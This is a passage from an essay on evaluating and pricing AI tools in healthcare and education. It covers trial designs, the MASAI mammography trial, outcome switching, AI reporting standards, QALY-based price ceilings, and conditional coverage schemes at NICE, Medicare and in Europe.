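| 2.1 to 3 points | A benefit, probably too small for the price | Pays less |
| 0.9 to 2.1 points | Anything from no benefit to a sufficient one | Pays provisionally during one further study |
| Under 0.9 points | Less benefit than the price requires | Stops paying |

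Both sides can work out their odds before they sign. If the tool truly cuts returns by 3 points, the seller has about a 50% chance of the full price, a 30% chance of a lower price, and a 17% chance of another study. The chance that the insurer drops the tool is 2.5%. If the tool does nothing, the insurer drops it about 80% of the time and pays for it after the first trial about 2.5% of the time. A seller who thinks a 50% chance of full payment is unfair can offer to fund a larger trial.

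The Dutch system of conditional coverage also relies on thresholds set in advance.

### Which design fits

Randomising individuals is the most efficient design and the easiest to analyse. It suits tools that affect one person at a time, such as a tutor that pupils use at home or software that reads a scan.

Randomising individual patients or students works badly when the clinician or teacher learns from the tool. A clinician who sees AI advice for half of her patients may learn from it and treat the other half better too, which hides some of the benefit. Randomising whole clinicians, classrooms or clinics prevents this but requires more participants, as shown above. Google's trial in Sierra Leone randomised classrooms because a teacher can't easily run two versions of the same lesson at once.

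In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, in a random order. Twelve hospitals might start without it, with three switching to it every two months. This fits a buyer who has already decided on a rollout but can't introduce the tool everywhere at once. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, suggest it for retesting a model that engineers have corrected after its performance slipped. The weakness is that more sites have the tool later in the study, so analysts must separate its effect from other changes over time. An AI update halfway through makes this harder, because the early and late sites have then received different products.

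Matched observational studies compare people who chose to use the tool with similar people who did not. They are cheap and can be very large, which makes them useful for studying rare harms and tools that everyone already has. But researchers can match people only on what they have recorded. Harrison and colleagues found that each additional question a pupil answered on Medly was associated with 0.18 more marks on the final test. They rightly declined to call this an effect, since keen pupils answer more questions. A payer should be reluctant to base a price on such evidence unless the apparent effect is too large for hidden differences to explain.

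Researchers can combine a non-inferiority hypothesis with any of these designs. They use it when a tool's main attraction is that it saves labour or money, and they need to show that outcomes are not worse by more than a stated margin.

### The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial, registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, is a good model because its researchers kept to their plan. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an alternative in which software called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and all of them could see the score.

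The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis. The researchers could have chosen the number of cancers found at screening, which they would have known years earlier, but the additional cancers found may include some that would never have harmed anyone. Among the first 80,000 women, screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the comparison group. About half of the difference was in situ cancer, an early form that may never spread.

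Interval cancers are still a surrogate for deaths, which the trial did not set out to count.

Because the AI was meant to save radiologists' time, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin. They would accept the AI procedure if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test this. They also planned a safety check at 80,000 women and could halt the trial if detection in the AI group was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against the usual 5. The rate was 6.1, so they continued. The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings.

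Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final result for 105,934 randomised women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), and the same share of healthy women correctly received the all-clear in both groups.

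The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside the margin of 1.20. If the margin had been 1.15, the same data would not have met it. The margin is a judgement about how much additional risk to women is acceptable to save radiologists' time, and it is credible only if made before anyone knows the result.

The plan also limits what a seller can claim. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The confidence interval includes zero reduction, and the researchers had listed superiority as a secondary hypothesis, which the data did not confirm. On these results, a health service would owe payment if it had agreed to pay for equal safety with less labour, but not if it had agreed to pay for fewer interval cancers.

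MASAI is limited as evidence for other countries because one unit read all the images, mostly with experienced radiologists, and the trial used one make of mammography machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* proposes a successor that randomises whole screening units in several countries, with the same software version everywhere and one threshold set centrally. That trial would be slow. MASAI took almost five years, from its first participant in April 2021 to its final result in January 2026.

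### What registration changed in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publication, unlike any of the earlier teams.

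Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If their investigators had not declared a primary outcome, they might have led with those results, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. They did rule out a change in placebo use, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Disappointing results are also normal in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, and that their results tended to be less favourable than those of the smaller trials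 before them. A payer who relies on a vendor's first small trial should expect a smaller effect in later, larger ones.

Registering a trial's primary outcome does not stop people from changing it later. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that a median of 31% of trials published a primary outcome that differed from the registered one. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* reported a figure of 33.4%, and the trials with changes reported larger effects. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found changes in 49% of registered trials, and only 16 of those 104 trials gave a reason.

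Some outcome changes are innocent, and the evidence on motive is mixed. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of 23 assessable changes favoured a significant result. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, only 6 of 16 did. But none of the articles on the 23 colorectal trials that changed their outcome disclosed the change, and about half of the trials in that sample had registered late. In *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, 11 of 39 switches replaced a clinical outcome with a surrogate, an easier measure.

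Journals have mostly failed to police this, but a payer is better placed to do so because it controls the money. It can refuse to count a trial registered after enrolment began, and it can write the registered outcome into the contract so that a better result on some other measure does not trigger payment.

### Reporting standards for AI trials

SPIRIT is a checklist of what a trial protocol should contain. In *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) added 15 items for AI, called SPIRIT-AI. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers should record the version of the system, how they select its inputs and deal with poor ones, what skill users need, how the output feeds into decisions, and how they will look for errors. CONSORT-AI has similar items for the report of the finished trial, so readers can compare what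 researchers planned with what they did.

DECIDE-AI is for an earlier stage, the first small studies with real users. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. A study at this stage should catch problems like the slow software and ignored alerts of AI Consult's first month.

These are standards for disclosure. A team could follow every item in SPIRIT-AI and still compare its tool with an unreasonably weak alternative.

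Few teams follow these reporting standards. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Only 23% fully reported the version of the system, 12% cited the standard, and none fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input.

The checklist is partly at fault because its designers wrote it for systems that analyse fixed data such as scans, whereas patients in a chatbot trial write the input as they go. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, and the same model can behave differently through a website than through a programming interface. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o's accuracy on four emergency cases fell from 100% to 89.4% when researchers raised a setting that makes its answers more varied. Ko and colleagues conclude that a usable record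 needs the base model and other components, the version and date, the means of access, the standing instructions and the settings.

### When the system changes during the trial

The simplest policy is to freeze the system. MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0 throughout, and the researchers kept the mammograms so that they could test later versions on them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* made this kind of comparison between versions 1.7 and 2.1. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but this is the easier measure. For interval cancers, which were MASAI's focus, the figure barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%). Retesting on stored images also can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

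Freezing a language model for five years would be impractical, and the seller may retire the old version anyway. The alternative is to decide in advance which changes to allow. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, engineers may recalibrate a sepsis warning system during the trial but not change its basic architecture. Each update first runs silently for seven days, and the team pauses or returns to the earlier version if preset triggers are met. Fosset and colleagues describe these rules for systems that predict risks, and consider them necessary but insufficient for language models.

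*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) shows a workable way to do this for TrialGPT 2.0, a language-model system that matches patients to trials. The researchers recorded the code, prompts, model and settings for each evaluation. They recommend treating any substantive change as a new version that needs local testing before clinical use.

If updates are allowed during the trial, the plan must specify whether to estimate the effect of the original version, had it never been changed, or the effect of the service with its updates. The effect with updates is much easier to estimate because it needs only a comparison of the two randomised groups. Estimating the effect of the original version requires a statistical model of what would have happened without the update. Randomising patients throughout the trial helps because each version then has its own control patients from the same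 weeks. A platform trial goes further and adds new versions as new groups under a single protocol.

Harrison and colleagues propose running short trials repeatedly instead. Their own trial lasted four weeks, and pupils with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised in their own way. Because so many pupils were missing and the test closely matched the material, they call this a provisional signal for later trials to check. Repeated short trials can quickly measure outcomes that appear early, and frontier models will probably need continuous measurement across versions. But four-week trials can't detect interval cancers.

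### Who holds the data and runs the analysis

The seller loses money if the result is bad, so it should not hold the outcome data or run the analysis. Neither should the payer, because a bad result lets it stop paying. A third party, such as a university trials unit, should do both for a fee that does not depend on the result.

MASAI came close to this. Cancer diagnoses came from hospital records and a regional cancer registry, not from the software company. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial and had no role in its design or analysis. However, the statistician helped design the trial, and another investigator leads a Norwegian screening programme that has a research agreement with Transpara's maker. These conflicts are modest, and the researchers declared them. OpenAI's part in analysing the first Penda study is a larger conflict. The result may still be right, but a payer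 would want someone else to repeat the analysis before basing payment on it.

Industry support need not ruin a trial if the other safeguards are in place. Of the 25 later trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, 23 had some industry funding or free drugs, and 21 of those found no significant benefit.

Who marks the outcome matters as much as who analyses it. In the Medly trial, AI marked the tests, but class teachers could amend the marks and may well have known which pupils had used the tutor. Google's Sierra Leone trial used outside marking, which was safer.

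SPIRIT recommends that researchers name who will see interim results, who can stop the trial and whether the data monitoring committee is independent of the sponsor. For a payment decision, the analyst should also write the analysis code in advance, test it on data with scrambled group labels and publish it. The seller still has to supply its version logs, and should be able to inspect the de-identified final dataset before the payer acts. If the seller finds that the analyst departed from the registered plan, the analyst corrects the error and reruns the analysis, but the payment does not change because the seller prefers a different analysis.

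## Setting a price from measured benefit

The insurer with the chest infection tool assumed that each avoided return visit was worth $200. A national health service needs a more consistent way to value results, because it could spend the same money on hip replacements or cancer drugs. Health technology assessors convert each product's effect into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculate the cost per QALY, and compare it with a limit.

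A QALY combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year at 70% quality counts as 0.7. Researchers usually get the quality score from a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and mood, and weight the answers by how the public rates each state of health.

Few trials of AI tools measure QALYs directly, so analysts use a model to estimate patients' later health from the trial result. For example, a trial of the chest X-ray tool might imply that one patient in every 1,000 starts cancer treatment early enough to live an additional year at 80% quality. That is a gain of 0.8 QALYs per 1,000 patients, or 0.0008 per patient, which is about seven hours of full health. No questionnaire could detect an average change that small. The estimate is reliable only if there is good evidence for each step between the software's alert and the patient's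 survival.

### From a QALY gain to a price

The tool in this example costs £15 per patient and saves £9 of staff time, so it adds £6 to the cost of each X-ray. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the added cost divided by the QALYs gained, both measured against current care:

£6 ÷ 0.0008 = £7,500 per QALY

The payer compares this ratio with a threshold, the most it will normally pay for one QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) applies the threshold. In April 2026 it raised the standard range from £20,000 to £30,000 up to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026). NICE should normally recommend a medicine below the range, and one above it does not count as cost-effective, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). Within the range, committees also consider matters such as uncertainty and innovation. NICE's guidance on the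 change covers technology appraisals, which are mostly of medicines, so using the same range for an AI device is an assumption.

Net benefit puts health and money into one figure:

net benefit = QALYs gained × threshold − added cost

At the lower end of the range, the net benefit is 0.0008 × £25,000 − £6 = £14 per patient. The highest justified price is the one that reduces the net benefit to zero. It equals the value of the health gain plus the savings, or £20 + £9 = £29 per patient.

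Now suppose the hospital has a long queue for CT scans, and only one patient in 8,000 gains that extra year. The software is just as accurate, but the highest justified price falls to £11.50.

| QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY at £15 | Net benefit at £15 | Highest justified price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | £7,500 | £14.00 | £29.00 |
| 0.0001 | £60,000 | −£3.50 | £11.50 |
| 0 | No QALYs gained | −£6.00 | £9.00 |

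The bottom row would apply to a tool like the one in the MASAI breast screening trial if a buyer credits it only with saving labour while keeping patients as safe as before. The buyer could still pay for such a tool, but no more than the saved labour is worth.

Net benefit is also safer than the ratio for comparing products. A tool that saves £6 and gains 0.0008 QALY has a ratio of −£7,500, and so does a tool that costs £6 more and loses 0.0008 QALY. Their net benefits are £26 and −£26.

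### Why £29 is a ceiling

If the health service pays £29, it has no net gain, because the fee equals the full value of the better health and the saved time. The vendor needs some of that value to recover its development costs, but reading one more X-ray costs it very little, so there is usually room to bargain. Competition also lowers the maximum price, because once a rival sells an equally good tool for £10, that tool becomes the comparator and the first vendor can justify charging only £10.

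The £9 saving needs checking too. If the tool saves each radiologist a few scattered minutes that nobody can use, the hospital saves no money. The added cost should include training and any further care the tool causes. If false alarms send 3 more patients in every 100 for a £100 CT scan, the ceiling drops by £3.

Patients can also differ widely in how much they benefit, which a single price doesn't reflect. The average gain of 0.0008 could come from a high-risk fifth of patients who gain 0.0036 each, while the other four-fifths gain 0.0001. At £15, using the tool on everyone produces a net benefit of £14,000 per 1,000 patients. Using it only on the high-risk fifth produces £16,800, because the hospital avoids a net loss of £3.50 on each of the other 800. A payer that pays per use therefore has to specify which patients qualify.

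The effect itself is also uncertain. Suppose an English clinic got the same result as the second Penda trial, a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, and each failure meant a loss of 0.01 QALY, or about four days of full health. The health effect would be worth between £3.25 and minus 25p per patient. Analysts usually run the model thousands of times with different plausible values and report how often the net benefit is positive. A payer can then set a cautious price, withhold part of the fee, or pay provisionally while researchers collect more data, as Germany does with some health apps.

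### Who decides what a QALY is worth

The price ceiling depends on the threshold as well as the trial. Raising the threshold from £20,000 to £25,000 lifted the example tool's ceiling from £25 to £29 without any new evidence about the tool. The health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament in *Prescription Drugs* that the government agreed to the rise as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. NICE accepted that elected ministers should decide how much a tax-funded service spends overall. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70.

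In principle, the threshold should reflect the health given up when the health service spends money on something new. In 2015, Claxton and colleagues, economists at the University of York, estimated that each additional QALY was costing the National Health Service (NHS) about £13,000. If that still holds, a product that costs £25,000 per QALY displaces more health than it creates. At £13,000 per QALY, the X-ray tool's ceiling would be £19.40, still above its £15 price. A payer can make this check easily, and a tool that passes at both figures is a safer purchase.

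### What NICE concluded about AI products

NICE wrote its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies in 2018 and 2019 and extended it in August 2022 to AI, including systems whose algorithms adapt. Under the framework, products that pose more risk to patients need more evidence, so software that helps diagnose cancer needs far more than an appointment app. The standards on value cover a product's likely economic impact and draw on the methods NICE uses for its formal guidance. A subset of the standards covers early deployment, when hospitals use a product while researchers gather more evidence.

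An early value assessment is a faster review of a product that might meet a pressing need but has little supporting evidence. Its purpose is to decide whether the NHS can use the product while evidence accumulates or should use it only in research.

NICE based its conclusions about stroke software on a diagnostics assessment. NeuroNews' *New UK NICE guidance endorses AI-derived software in stroke assessments* reports that in January 2024 NICE restricted 11 products to research, with companies or research funders paying for access. It allowed hospitals to use two others, e-Stroke and RapidAI, in ordinary care while generating more evidence. It required a health professional to review the scans and told hospitals to keep their existing reporting procedures.

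The missing evidence included whether the software makes clinicians better at identifying patients who need treatment to dissolve or remove a clot. Without that, an analyst can't fill in the QALY term of the formula. Suppose each additional clot removal gains one QALY. If the software leads to one more removal per 500 patients scanned, the health gain is worth £50 per scan, but if it leads to one more per 5,000, the gain is worth £5. A buyer can't tell which price is closer from the accuracy of the software tested without clinicians.

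In May 2024 NICE moved one of the 11 products, Viz, into the permitted group because it now had a high enough class of CE mark, the European safety certification for devices. The certification was not new evidence that patients recovered better.

NICE also had little chance to influence adoption. According to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs two AIs for stroke diagnosis in NHS*, 99 of England's 107 stroke units already had some form of AI at the time of the analysis, which left few units to serve as a comparison group.

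According to NICE's draft guidance, several stakeholders valued the software because it moved scans quickly between hospitals, which the NHS's own imaging systems could not do without expensive upgrades. Faster sharing can help specialists decide sooner whether to transfer a patient. But the AI's price should be set by comparing it with the cheapest good way of sharing images, or the vendor will be paid a premium for transferring files.

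NICE was more cautious about chest X-rays. In September 2023, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* called for more research on the software it assessed for patients referred by family doctors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays* lists 14 products, including Annalise CXR, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. Evidence was lacking on how the software affects clinicians' decisions, the number of patients they send for CT, the time to diagnosis, and the cost of all this. These are nearly all the inputs to the £29 calculation.

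Three months earlier, the government had announced a £21 million fund for diagnostic AI, with chest X-rays among its priorities. NICE notes that the winning hospital trusts are to evaluate the software while using it. These evaluations could fill the gaps, though much depends on whether they have a proper comparison group.

When NICE assessed AI that looks for lung nodules on CT scans, too little of the data could be generalised to the British population, according to BioWorld's *UK's NICE says AI-assisted detection of lung nodules not ready*. The mix of smokers, scanners and incidental nodules in a study affects the QALY gain, so a price that is fair in one country can be too high in another.

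### Prices based on costs or authorisation

In the United States, Medicare has mostly priced medical AI without calculating its health benefit. According to an article reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Medicare has largely relied on vendors' own valuations when paying for AI. In January 2026 it began paying physicians a national rate of just over $1,000 for AI that analyses plaque in the coronary arteries. US health economists often use $100,000 per QALY as a rough limit. At that limit, the analysis would have to gain each patient 0.01 QALY, or save $1,000 on other tests, to justify its price. It may well do so for some patients, but Medicare pays the same rate whether or not it does.

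The U.S. Senate's *Health Tech Investment Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Rounds, Heinrich and Blackburn, would write a similar approach into law. It covers AI services delivered through devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved. Medicare would place each service in a payment band for new hospital outpatient technology, based on costs the manufacturer submits, including invoice or subscription prices, staff and overheads. The service would stay in a new-technology band for at least five years, though Medicare could move it to a different one.

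Under such a rule, the payment for the X-ray tool would be the same whether the tool gained 0.0008 QALY or 0.0001. A vendor that raised its invoice price could also raise the cost on which Medicare bases the payment. FDA authorisation does not solve this, because the agency does not assess whether a device is worth its price. It clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

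AuntMinnie's *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill* reports the sponsors' reasonable argument that Medicare has no consistent way to pay for these products, which slows adoption and keeps them from patients. Five years of stable payment would also give Medicare billing data for setting a permanent rate. But billing data show how often hospitals use a tool and what they charge, not whether patients do better. The bill could fix this by requiring manufacturers to study outcomes during the five years. Iversen (2025), in *New bill aims to streamline Medicare reimbursement for AI-enabled medical devices*, reported that a bipartisan group had introduced a House version in December 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 1399 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the Senate bill still in committee in mid-2026.

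Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe criticised payment by inputs in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explained the argument in an interview with the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI, *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*). Medicare's fee schedule values a service largely by the clinician time and skill it takes. An AI service needs little of either once it is running, so payments based on clinicians' work can lead to overspending and overuse.

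Navathe compares AI with prescription drugs, which are also expensive to develop and cheap to produce. But unlike a drug's molecule, an AI product can change, so a price that reflected its value last year may not do so now. One of Medicare's supplementary payments for new hospital technology requires the product to add substantial cost, which gives developers a reason to set a high price. Navathe thinks that coverage with evidence development may be Medicare's only existing way to consider clinical effectiveness, and that Congress may have to give the agency new powers.

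The agency that runs Medicare is moving slowly toward paying for measured benefit. In July 2026 it proposed to label 36 billing codes as "software as a medical service" and to move 21 of them into new-technology bands close to their existing rates. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare payment, called this a structured "holding pen" rather than a full value-based method. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that Medicare recognised the software category in a November payment rule, and that officials were still working out how to value some of the services. A separate roadmap that month proposed outcome-based payment for AI in chronic disease, prevention and screening.

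PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants wanted the price to start high enough to encourage adoption and then fall as use grows and evidence accumulates. If the opening price is low, hospitals may avoid the tool or use it only where it is profitable.

Stanford's business school published a proposal to pay physicians for the care they deliver and let them buy whatever AI helps. This is simpler because Medicare would not have to price every product. But a clinic on a fixed fee would pay up to £9 for the X-ray tool, the value of the staff time it saves. It would have no financial reason to pay for the £20 of better health unless its fee depended on outcomes.

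### Objections to QALYs

Disabled people and their advocates object that the formula gives disabled people's lives less value. If a tool adds a year of life, that year is worth £15,000 at the lower threshold for a patient with a quality score of 0.6 and £25,000 for a patient in full health. The scores come from the general public, who often rate life with a disability as worse than disabled people do. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act bars Medicare from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage or payment.

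Defenders reply that NICE uses QALYs to judge a product for everyone who would receive it, not to choose between individual patients. That weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because a life-extending tool for a condition that causes lasting disability would still earn less. A better answer is to count every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's disability. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit, reports this measure alongside QALYs. However, the measure gives a tool no credit for improving the quality of the added years. A payer can calculate a price from each measure and closely examine any tool for which the two prices differ much.

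The objection about equity is that a QALY counts the same whether it goes to someone who already has good care or to someone who has had little. NICE can accept higher prices where a disease involves significant health inequalities, as with a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, and it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. The extra money spent on these exceptions would otherwise have bought care for other patients. For AI, the more common problem is probably that the software works less well for some groups. Reporting the QALY gain for each group would show this before the payer agrees on an average price.

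The formula also leaves out most benefits beyond health. NICE's standard analysis counts patients' health and the costs to the NHS and social services, so it does not count a day off work that an AI triage service saves a patient. Some of this is justified, because counting lost wages would favour treatments for people in work over those for pensioners, and the health budget would be paying for gains that go to employers. A buyer that values patients' time can report the hours saved next to the net benefit and decide before the trial how much it would pay for them.

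### Schools and other public services

Education has no widely accepted equivalent of the QALY threshold, but a school can base its price limit on its best alternative. Suppose small-group tutoring costs £300 per pupil and raises maths scores by 0.2 standard deviations. That works out at £1,500 per standard deviation. The Tennessee pupils who used Khan Academy with its AI tutor gained about 0.07 standard deviations, which at that rate would justify spending up to £105 per pupil per year on software, devices and staff time combined. If practice without the AI tutor produces much the same gain, almost no extra spending on the tutor would be justified.

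Test scores are a narrow measure, and a gain that fades by the following year is worth less than one that lasts. The learning-adjusted year of schooling combines time in school with how much pupils learn there, which makes programmes easier to compare across countries. It has no monetary value attached, so a ministry would still have to choose the most it would pay for each year.

For services with no test score, the closest equivalent may be the wellbeing-adjusted life year, which the British Treasury valued at £13,000 in 2019 prices. This is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose an AI tool helps a council decide benefit claims ten days sooner, and claimants' life satisfaction is half a point higher once they have a decision. The gain is worth about £178 per claim, plus any staff time saved. If the tool also causes wrongful refusals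 that take 90 days to correct, one refusal for every nine claims would cancel the gain to claimants.

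## Paying provisionally while evidence is collected

The highest justified price for the chest X-ray tool was £29 per patient if one patient in 1,000 gained an extra year of life, but £11.50 if only one in 8,000 did. A health service that doesn't know which is true could refuse the tool until someone finds out, or pay for it despite the uncertainty. Under coverage with evidence development (CED), it would instead pay for a limited time and decide after a study.

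### From evidence gap to decision

Medicare has used coverage with evidence development (CED) since 2005. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, last revised the procedure in *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024).

By law, Medicare normally pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and the trials that get a product onto the market often can't show that. They may have enrolled younger and healthier patients than Medicare's, or measured a scan result rather than survival. If the product looks promising despite these gaps, CMS can propose CED and specify what evidence is missing. For the X-ray tool, the missing evidence might be on whether patients start treatment earlier at hospitals with long CT queues.

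The next step is an approved study. Before it starts, a sponsor such as the manufacturer registers the study, commits to a timetable and gives CMS the protocol and analysis plan. The sponsor also agrees with CMS on how large an effect would count as success. CMS accepts studies without randomisation for some questions, but a sponsor must justify leaving out a comparison group. A sponsor that proposes a surrogate outcome should cite published studies that validate it.

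Medicare then pays for the product, but only for patients who take part in an approved study. Economists call this "only in research". Some countries instead pay for every eligible patient while researchers follow a sample, which economists call "only with research".

Finally, CMS plans to re-examine the evidence at a date tied to the study's completion. It can then cover the product nationally without the study condition, keep the condition, refuse coverage, or remove the national rule and leave the decision to the regional contractors that handle Medicare's claims. CMS states that conditional coverage should not last indefinitely, but sets no maximum length.

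### What the option to stop is worth

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to judge whether a study is worth its cost. They compare the outcome a payer can expect if it decides now with the outcome it can expect if it decides after seeing the study's results.

Suppose an AI tool is equally likely to produce a net benefit of £20 per patient or a net loss of £15. About 200,000 patients a year would use it for five years. If the health service adopts it at once, the expected value is 0.5 × £20 − 0.5 × £15 = £2.50 per patient, or £2.5 million for the million patients over the five years.

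Suppose a one-year study costing £2 million would show which figure is right, and the health service covers everyone in the meantime. The first year is worth 200,000 × £2.50 = £0.5 million. In the other four years the health service keeps the tool only if it works, so those years are worth 0.5 × 800,000 × £20 = £8 million. Subtracting the cost of the study leaves a total of £6.5 million.

If the health service can never withdraw coverage, it can't act on the study's results. The tool is still worth £2.5 million on average, and the health service has spent £2 million on the study.

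| What the health service does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuses the tool | £0 |
| Adopts it at once for five years | £2.5m |
| Covers everyone during the study, then decides | £6.5m |
| Covers only study patients, then decides | About £6.0m |
| Covers everyone during the study, but can never withdraw | £0.5m |

Real payers can sometimes withdraw coverage, but not always. If w is the probability that the health service drops the tool when it fails, provisional coverage is worth £0.5 million + w × £6 million. It beats immediate adoption only if w is above one in three. It beats covering study patients alone only if w is above about 92%, because a payer that never extended the tool to everyone has much less coverage to withdraw.

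Unrecoverable installation costs are another reason to prefer the smaller scheme. If installing the tool everywhere would cost hospitals more than £1 million, the health service is better off waiting for the result before doing so.

Each additional year of study also lowers the value by £1.5 million, because the health service spends that year treating patients with a tool that may be harming them. If the study takes more than about three years and eight months, adopting the tool immediately would have been better.

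The example assumes that the study always gives the right answer. If it is wrong 10% of the time, whether the tool works or not, provisional coverage is still worth £5.1 million.

Drummond, Federici and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe*, found that none of the European countries with CED for devices had formally used this kind of analysis. A full version needs a cost-effectiveness model, which many payers lack the data or staff to build. Drummond and colleagues recommend that payers at least consider the same questions informally, including how much it would cost to reverse the decision. A rough version like the one above fits on a single page.

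### Medicare's 27 therapies

The record on withdrawing provisional coverage is poor, and Medicare's is the longest. *Coverage With Evidence Development: Where Are We Now?* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) traced all 27 therapies and services that Medicare had covered on condition of further study since 2005. CMS had dropped the study condition and kept national coverage for four of them, after between 4 and 12 years. It had removed the national rule for two others, artificial hearts after 13 years and home oxygen for cluster headaches after 10. The other 21 were still in the programme, one after 16 years.

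CMS has approved more than 120 studies, and 42 of them have produced evidence so far. The bigger problem is that decisions had no deadline. Zeitler and colleagues argue that companies hesitate to fund a study when they can't tell how long it will last or what result would count as success. The researchers found no feature of a therapy that predicted whether or how it would leave the programme.

Whether provisional payment produces evidence depends largely on whether someone has a reason to run the study. A few manufacturers stood to gain a large new market from implantable defibrillators, devices that restart a failing heart, and the cardiologists' professional body ran a registry of patients for more than 12 years. But hospitals never made the data collection part of their routine work, so they had good reason to stop when CMS dropped the requirement in 2018. Home oxygen had no such backer.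 CMS agreed in 2011 to pay for it within studies, but nobody proposed one, and CMS gave up on the plan in 2021. An AI tool that hospitals can download for free could have the same problem, since no vendor would profit from proving that it works.

Medicare paid conditionally for amyloid PET for ten years without reaching a national decision on whether the scans improve patients' health. These brain scans detect deposits of amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. From September 2013, CMS paid for one scan per patient per lifetime, within approved studies. In *Beta Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography in Dementia and Neurodegenerative Disease* (2023), CMS removed the national rule and left coverage to the regional contractors, which gave patients easier access.

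CMS has tried to speed up the start of the process. *Medicare Program; Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies* (2024) created the TCET pathway for devices with the "breakthrough" label, which the FDA gives to promising products for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. According to MedTech Dive, CMS aims to settle national coverage within six months of FDA authorisation, but plans to accept at most five devices a year, though it expected about eight nominations. The device industry's lobby group objected to the limit and to the exclusion of diagnostics.

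In August 2026 CMS proposed a faster route to coverage in *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway*. CMS and the FDA would agree on the outcomes before the main trial, and CMS would propose coverage on the day the FDA authorises the device. CMS would use CED to fill any remaining gaps in the evidence, mostly for riskier devices. This order is better because a manufacturer can collect the evidence Medicare needs in the trial it has to run anyway. But the proposal would do little for most AI software that the FDA clears as equivalent to an older product, because it admits such devices only in narrow circumstances.

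Neither pathway sets a date on which conditional coverage ends by itself.

### Europe's device schemes

Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe*, interviewed 25 decision-makers in 2019 and identified 78 recent schemes in seven countries. They could find the final decision for 24 of them. In 22 of those, the payer confirmed coverage or prolonged the conditional period because the data were poor.

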